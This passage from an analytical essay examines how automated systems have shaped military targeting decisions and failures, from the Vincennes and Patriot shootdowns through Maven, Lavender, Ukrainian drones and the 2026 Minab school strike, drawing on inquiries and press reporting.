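The radar measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude but could not determine its size. The ship also transmitted identification queries, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655's transponder replied throughout with a code in the mode that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can use it too. Aegis recorded the code correctly, and the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft had sent it. Aegis can fire automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself.

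His crew made two serious mistakes. About three minutes after take-off, an operator announced that the aircraft had sent a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment read such codes only from around the distance he set, and the setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it on Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, in weather that carried its signal unusually far. Another operator then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

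The second mistake concerned altitude. As the aircraft came within 15 nautical miles, the officer in charge of tactical information began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. It never stopped climbing, as the recordings show:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitudes crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 to 11,000 feet |
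| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Several of the operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Two Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously fits new data to it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the officer may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken the numbers for altitudes in thousands of feet.

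The circumstances made checking difficult. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. Rogers had known of the possible air threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and the reports of a descent had begun only 20 to 30 seconds earlier. The crew had the civilian timetable in the room, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged it to be no threat, although it was not heading for his ship.

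The large screens could not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to select it on a console, read its altitude from a small display and compare that with an earlier reading. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had such a display directly in front of him but did not consult it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

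The senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and sent him a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive and had the letter withdrawn. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. The tapes cannot resolve the disagreement, because they did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers selected on their own consoles.

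The title of Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings, and Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. But he and Fogarty recommended redesigning the large screens to include altitude. Fogarty also wanted a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. These changes would have addressed both of the crew's mistakes, so the recommendations imply more fault in the design than the findings do.

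The way Aegis numbered aircraft may also have been flawed. It first gave Flight 655 the number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. According to *Today in Aviation History*, on the website of the small Moore County Airport, the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, so an officer who asked about the old number learned that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The official timeline partly supports this account. Two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Aegis had the airliner at about 380 knots, but the ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445. However, the timeline doesn't show the other aircraft descending, and Fogarty did not connect that aircraft with the false reports.

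In the inquiry, the US military was also investigating itself, without the airliner's flight recorders or any other evidence from Iran. The ship's crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the ship was inside Iranian waters when it opened fire on the gunboats, and that the admiral who had given permission did not know this. Iran later sued the United States, and the two governments settled.

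### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot battery's computers use radar data to classify each object as an aircraft or a type of missile, and show the result to the crew as an icon on a screen. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it.

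In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, explains that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, which the Army built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to manage each step of an engagement, so the Army switched to automatic. It was pleased with the results and afterwards cut both the training and the experience level of its crews. Hawley had warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992.

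The Tornado was returning from a mission when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. US Central Command found that the aircraft's identification transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary criticised the classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew had about a minute to decide and no second source to consult. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the software.

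Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Eleven days after the first shootdown, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the evidence that the track was false looked much clearer afterwards than it had in those few seconds.

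The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine real missiles. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, including the two friendly aircraft. So although there was only one fatal misclassification per 20,500 sorties, 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. The same problem arises when searching a province for a few military vehicles, where even a low error rate produces many false alerts.

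The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. It also found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone", without data from other radars. The automatic operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It said it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified.

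The Army's general in charge of air defence had meanwhile asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", a tendency that psychologists have since studied in the laboratory. Hawley answered that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. After the war, the Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

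### Trusting the machine and misreading it

The two cases seem to call for opposite remedies, because the Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their computer and the Vincennes crew misread correct information from theirs. A general instruction to trust the computer more would have helped in the Vincennes case but done harm in the Patriot case, and an instruction to trust it less would have done the reverse.

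The Vincennes crew did not distrust Aegis, and most of them thought they were acting on its data. Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder codes correctly, but this did not establish whether the aircraft was hostile. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a civilian code and fly along a civilian air route. Even with accurate data, a program that fired at any unidentified aircraft that took off from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655.

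Both crews had a person with the authority to stop the attack. On the Vincennes, that person would have had to consult a small display during a gunfight. In the Patriot case, he would have had to remember what "ready" meant for a battery in automatic mode, then abort within a few seconds. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses both cases to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Early findings of human error therefore call for caution, though bad design and bad decisions can contribute to the same accident.

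### Automatic close-in guns

Governments order inquiries after disasters, and no board studied the days when Patriot crews correctly ignored friendly aircraft, so the inquiries cannot establish how often such systems fail. The eleven engagements of 2003 come closest to providing a failure rate, but they cover one short campaign and very few launches.

Automatic close-in defences have a much longer record. American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, since 1980. Once activated, it can search for an incoming missile, track it and fire without human action. Many navies use it, and it has rarely hit the wrong target. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship USS Missouri, but nobody was injured. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for it, and both crew members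 survived.

The gun's task is much easier than Patriot's. It defends one ship at a range of about a mile and engages objects approaching that ship fast, which few friendly aircraft do. Leaving it off is also risky. When two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, its Phalanx was on standby. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision a year later. In 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen after it had come within about a mile of the ship.

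This record does not provide an error rate either, because navies do not publish how many hours their guns spend free to fire. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes had one working Phalanx, which was in automatic mode but which the crew had set to "hold fire". That morning counts towards the gun's years of service but does not show whether it would have fired at the wrong target.

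## Targeting systems observed in use since 2022

Engineers built SAGE, Aegis and Patriot around particular radars and weapons. The systems that American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces have used since 2022 take in many kinds of data and support attacks with many kinds of weapon, so software is now involved in almost every step of the kill chain. Nobody has published logs from these systems comparable to the Aegis tapes that Fogarty used. Outsiders know about them mostly from officials who run them, companies that sell them and officers who spoke anonymously.

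### Maven, from drone video to strike orders

In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, a Marine intelligence officer named Drew Cukor listed al-Qaeda targets in Excel and diagrammed the links between them in PowerPoint, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book. Cukor became the first head of Project Maven in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes him recalling that before such software, staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

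Google worked on Maven's drone-video software until 2018, when its employees protested, and Palantir, a data integration company, took over soon afterwards. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers delivered new versions and soldiers tested them. When the weather changed and the detection software got worse, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

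The present system covers most of the steps from analyzing an image to striking a target. Software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A user clicks a box to turn it into a detection and sends it to a queue for approval. Another program then proposes aircraft or other weapons for the attack and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

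Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026 and described the first step as "left click, right click, left click", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In its demonstrations, Palantir mentions more than 150 data sources.

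Combining the systems removes a lot of copying, which was slow and caused mistakes. But each time one person handed a target to another, the second person could notice if something was wrong. Palantir's platform can now remove more of these handovers. After talking to the company's representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan wrote in *Special Report*, a news article for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of the platform can run automatically once a person has approved a target, connecting the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

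### Targets per day and seconds per target

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Most of them probably do not select targets. The Marine Corps, for instance, had 5,500 users in one month and also files routine situation reports through Maven (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley's claim that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

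The most quoted figures come from Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began in 2026. Officials say that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Figures for shorter periods show that the pace dropped quickly:

| Period | Targets claimed | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 2.9 minutes |
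| All 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes |

After the fourth day, the average was about 320 targets a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the pre-Maven figure.

It is also unclear how many of these targets the software found. Stanley said Maven helped "identify and coordinate" the attacks, according to a paraphrase in GovCIO's *DoW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. That phrase covers both discovering a launcher and assigning an aircraft to a barracks that has been on a list for ten years. Opening strikes usually draw heavily on lists that planners prepared before the war. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that one missile hit the school in Minab on the first day.

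Many teams can check targets at once, so each check may have taken longer than the 4.2-minute interval between targets. Calculating the time per decision requires knowing how many people shared the work, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco, who reported that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell had matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team had watched one exercise and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, none of whom she quoted by name. The figure compares an exercise with a war, and it leaves out the developers and model trainers on whom the 20 people depend. Palantir has since repeated the figure to advertise the product, as The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges* shows, so its appearance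 in many articles is not further confirmation.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In Probasco's 2024 paper, army leaders hoped their soldiers would choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, and neither source describes a measurement of these rates.

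If 20 people had to handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. With 2,000 people, each recommendation could get two hours of one person's time. This is only an illustration, since the staffing and recommendation figures come from different settings. In the war in Iran, US forces went through 13,000 targets in 912 hours, or about 14 an hour. At that rate, even a cell of 20 working around the clock could have spent 84 minutes of one person's time on each target. The published totals are therefore compatible with either careful checking or hardly any.

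### Intelligence reports that no person handles

Tom's Hardware also reported that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. That date is probably a year late. Breaking Defense had quoted Admiral Whitworth's remarks in June 2025 (Freedberg, 2025), and in them he said his agency was already producing these reports and that they were reaching military commanders, the defence secretary and the president.

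Each report carries the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also indicates whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result. NGA would not release a sample.

The label "no human hands" therefore applies to some intelligence reports, not to the strikes. Whitworth added that a human might need to double-check the model when it is used for targeting or for warning of attacks. But a commander may well act on a machine-made report that a launcher has moved, and the label does not require him to have someone look at the image first.

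### The language model and the January 2026 strategy

According to Terrill, the US military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Maven's language model lets analysts ask questions about this material in ordinary English. Former NGA technologist Sean Batir told Manson that such models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections made by the image software and help develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told her that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times as fast, but nobody has published a test of either.

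An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture underneath it in seconds. But if a language model has summarised 500 reports in a paragraph, she has to read many of them to find out whether it left out the one that mentions a clinic.

Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had integrated Anthropic's language model Claude and that US forces were using Maven widely against Iran. This does not show that Claude proposed any target, because Maven has other functions that need no language model. After a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the Marine Corps said it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pentagon has since made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google for its classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear whose models Maven would use.

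Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, will put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching several databases, comparing the results and drafting a recommendation. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has launched the project with US Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

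Tom's Hardware quotes the strategy's view that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements. Two months later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent program with its own budget line, and promised this would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards".

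Feinberg's deadline was the end of September 2026, and the Pentagon has not confirmed meeting it. In August an official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The U.S. Marine Corps message *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* already calls Maven "a Joint Program of Record", but this may refer to NGA's part of the original Project Maven, which gained that status in 2023.

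The public now knows less about who is in charge. The CDAO has become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website names only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the Maven director appointed that summer had already left the post. In late November the Pentagon would not say who had replaced her. Maven is hardly a temporary experiment any more, whatever its budget status, and $1.5 billion has been requested for 2027 to expand access to it.

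### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used at least two programs that propose targets in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people. Much of the public evidence comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His anonymous sources were seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services for *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) and six intelligence officers for *"Lavender"* (2024).

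The army has openly promoted Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the software produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and the army attacked half of them. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or one every 3.4 minutes. It had attacked between 5,000 and 6,000 in the 51-day war of 2014. Software cannot explain all of that increase, because Israel had also changed its aims and its rules on civilian deaths. One of Abraham's sources said officers felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

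According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members. It then searched for people with similar features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The army set the score above which a man counted as a target, and at its peak the list of targets held as many as 37,000 people.

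About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the data behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. The definition of "correct" is a bigger problem than the sample size, since even 300 names would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. An officer who worked with the data scientists said that they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term as loosely, the true error rate was higher. The officers also said that the army moved the threshold, which would have changed the error rate each time.

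One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or 26 working days. The main check was whether the target was a man. This could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had sold it to a male neighbour.

Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed him there. The officers said that for low-ranking men the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike in the first weeks, and skipped the usual assessment of who had been killed. Without it, the army had no good way to discover when Lavender was wrong.

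The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A week later, The Guardian (2024), in *IDF colonel discusses "data science magic powder" for locating terrorists*, described a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. He explained how, in the 2021 war, software had used known members of a militant group to find unknown ones, and stressed that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. The anonymous officers are still the only source for the 20-second figure.

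Later reporting has supported other parts of the account. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, 2024) drew on military records and more than 100 interviews. It reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed. It also found that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then turned to AI to find new ones. *Israel built an "AI factory" for war* (The Washington Post, 2024) reported that when the war began, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

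In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. That September, Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli defence ministry unit after the same outlets reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of phone calls on the company's servers.

### Delta and the microphones

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, is a shared digital map that runs on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. Volunteers from a drone reconnaissance group called Aerorozvidka started it, and the government approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. Units add what they see through drones, satellites and cameras, and other units nearby can use the entries to plan an attack. Software called Avengers marks vehicles in the video that drones send to Delta. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that Avengers detects up to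 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though this may count the same tank more than once if it appears in several videos.

In January 2026 Ukraine's government reported almost 820,000 video-confirmed drone hits on Russian targets during 2025. That is one every 38 seconds, far higher than the American rate in Iran, but it suggests much less automation because thousands of crews were each flying one drone at a time, mostly by hand and at targets such as a single soldier or lorry. The total is hard to verify. Units can exchange points earned from confirmed hits for new drones, which gives them a reason to film every attack and to claim as much as the video allows.

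Ukraine mounts microphones on poles to detect attack drones that fly too low for many radars. Software compares the sound with that of known engines and works out the drone's position from small differences in when the sound reaches several microphones. Sound from a drone 3.4 kilometres away takes 10 seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour travels another 500 metres in that time, so the software also has to predict its path. The software sends the track to the tablets of crews waiting with machine guns and other light weapons.

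General James Hecker, then the US Air Force's commander in Europe, said in July 2024 that Ukraine had almost 10,000 acoustic sensors for detecting drones, costing $400 to $500 each. In one raid, he said, crews shot down 80 of 84 drones. A single raid does not establish an average, but the division of work is sensible. Software does the listening, which people cannot do across a whole country, and gunners usually see or hear the drone before they shoot, so mistaking a motorbike for a drone usually causes only a needless alert.

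### Drones that guide themselves at the end

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and explosives, and a pilot steers them by video. The radio link often fails just before impact because the drone drops behind trees or buildings, or because the target has a jammer. Some drones now carry a small computer that can steer them over this last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software finds the same pattern of pixels in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

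The pilot still chooses the target, so this system is closer to a "fire and forget" missile than to a drone that searches for its own targets. But if a civilian car pulls up beside the target during those 18 seconds and the link is down, the pilot can't call off the attack. The software can also lose its lock in smoke or switch to a similar-looking object.

Kateryna Bondar (2025), in the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that self-guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the low starting figure makes the gain look large. Jakub Jajcay (2025), a Slovak volunteer, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*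 that 43 per cent of his unit's ordinary drone flights hit their target. The share fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the unit had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Self-guidance would help with jamming but not with weather or a faulty detonator.

AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024 and 2025, the most recent years with usable figures. Bondar reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024 out of nearly 2 million drones, or about 0.5 per cent. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance computers under a Pentagon contract, while Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones. Other companies sell similar devices, so the true share was higher than these figures show.

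The most famous case is Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Pilots steered drones that had crossed Russia hidden in lorries. The Ukrainian security service (SBU) said that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI. The SBU had an interest in promoting its technology, but its claim is plausible because parked bombers are large, stationary and rarely near similar-looking objects, which makes them among the easiest targets for such software.

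### Data volume, speed and jamming

Software's part in the attack differs considerably between the three countries:

| Step | United States | Israel | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and label | Software marks objects in images | Software rates people and analyses sites | Software marks vehicles and listens for drones |
| Nominate | User selects a detection; agents planned | Software | Mostly people |
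| Choose weapon | Software ranks, user picks | Software proposes, officers approve | Crew or commander |
| Approve | Person | Person, about 20 seconds in some cases | Crew or commander |
| Final approach | Pilot or guided weapon | Pilot or guided weapon | Pilot, or software on a few drones |
| Assess | People, with results stored in Maven | People, but skipped for low-ranking men | People, using drone video |

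(The Israeli entry for weapons refers to Fire Factory, a program that Bloomberg described in 2023. It calculates bomb loads and assigns approved targets to aircraft.)

Officials usually attribute delegation to the volume of data, which explains why software searches the imagery but not why an officer approves a man's death in 20 seconds. If Israel had spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names, 200 analysts could have finished in about 23 eight-hour days.

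Speed is a better explanation at the approval stage, though officials use the word both for deadlines imposed by an attack and for deadlines they set themselves. A missile approaching a ship leaves the crew seconds to respond. A headquarters that wants 1,000 targets on the first day has chosen its own deadline, often for good military reasons, such as hitting launchers before they can fire back. The US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the Army's aim as "human decisions at machine speed". In Gaza, the pressure came largely from commanders who wanted more targets after the vetted ones had run out. The "Where's Daddy?" system added to the urgency because a man who had just come home might leave again.

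Jamming is different because it cuts the pilot's link to the drone whether or not anyone wants to delegate control, and more staff or time would not restore it. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that unroll a hair-thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot break this link, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, so self-guiding drones still appeal to both armies. But for an attack on one vehicle within reach of the fibre, jamming alone does not force anyone to hand over control for the last 18 seconds.

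The three causes therefore need different remedies. Better filtering helps with data volume, adding targets to the list more slowly helps with self-imposed speed, and a cable connection helps with jamming. Language models mostly help with data volume, although officials often promote them as a way to increase speed.

### Whether people keep the final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Middle East during the Iran campaign, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. A former senior defence official who was critical of the Pentagon's publicity told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

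Nothing in the public record contradicts these statements as descriptions of formal authority. Even the officers who criticised Lavender said that a person approved each target. They objected to delegation in practice, which Cooper's statement does not address.

People in authority chose to give software some of this control. The Pentagon announced its targeting agents in advance, Ukraine buys guidance computers so that drones can finish an attack on their own, and Israel's army, if the officers are right, approved the use of Lavender's list after a test. Critics often describe the change as a drift, in which control passes to software without anyone deciding that it should. That description better fits the time and attention behind each approval, which can fall from 10 minutes to two without any change in orders.

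An outsider could test this using the share of proposals that people reject, which all three armies could probably produce. If a tenth of the software's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should reject at least 5 per cent of all proposals. A log with hardly any rejections would mean that they were adding very little. The nearest available figure is Kochavi's remark that Israel attacked half of Gospel's proposals in 2021, but he did not say how many of the rest had been rejected by officers and how many the air force had not yet attacked.

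## Investigations of strikes that killed civilians

None of the three armies publishes how often its reviewers reject a proposed target, but after a strike on the wrong target, investigators can examine who could have stopped it. The best-documented recent example is the American attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Researchers have also counted civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven came into use there, to look for an effect across many strikes.

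### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites, a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's reconstruction of the strike, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, uses commercial satellite images that show separate walls and entrances, apparently finished by 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch with play markings on the ground next to it. The school operated openly, less than 100 yards from the base.

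At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no link to the main military intelligence database, which supplies targeting information. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such a list had taken hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven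 to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The site passed through the remaining stages of review without anyone from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams looking at it.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then struck the building and its grounds. The article *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from Iran's Mehr News, gives the time as about 11:15 a.m. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

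Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170. Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children, while UN and Iranian officials had reported at least 168 in March. Mehr News quotes Thomas Massie, a Republican member of Congress, as counting at least 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

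### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials involved in the inquiry, and by early March a preliminary review had found this likely. Admiral Cooper of Centcom ordered a full investigation and told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July. The next day President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

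The investigators had almost finished their report by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN story that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the attack. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike by 22 November, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) summarised an article in The Atlantic. The Atlantic also reported that members of Congress now need Hegseth's personal approval for Pentagon help with visits to Centcom's region. The Pentagon refused a senator's request to visit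 Centcom's base in Qatar.

Most of what is known about the military's internal workings in this case comes from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and they said they could not share everything they knew. Outsiders can check the walls and the playground against commercial satellite pictures, but not the 2019 note, the few minutes of list-making or what Centcom's staff expected of Maven. The officials described an accumulation of small failures instead of one catastrophic decision. That may well be true, but it also spares any single office most of the blame, and the Pentagon is again investigating itself, as it did after the Vincennes shootdown.

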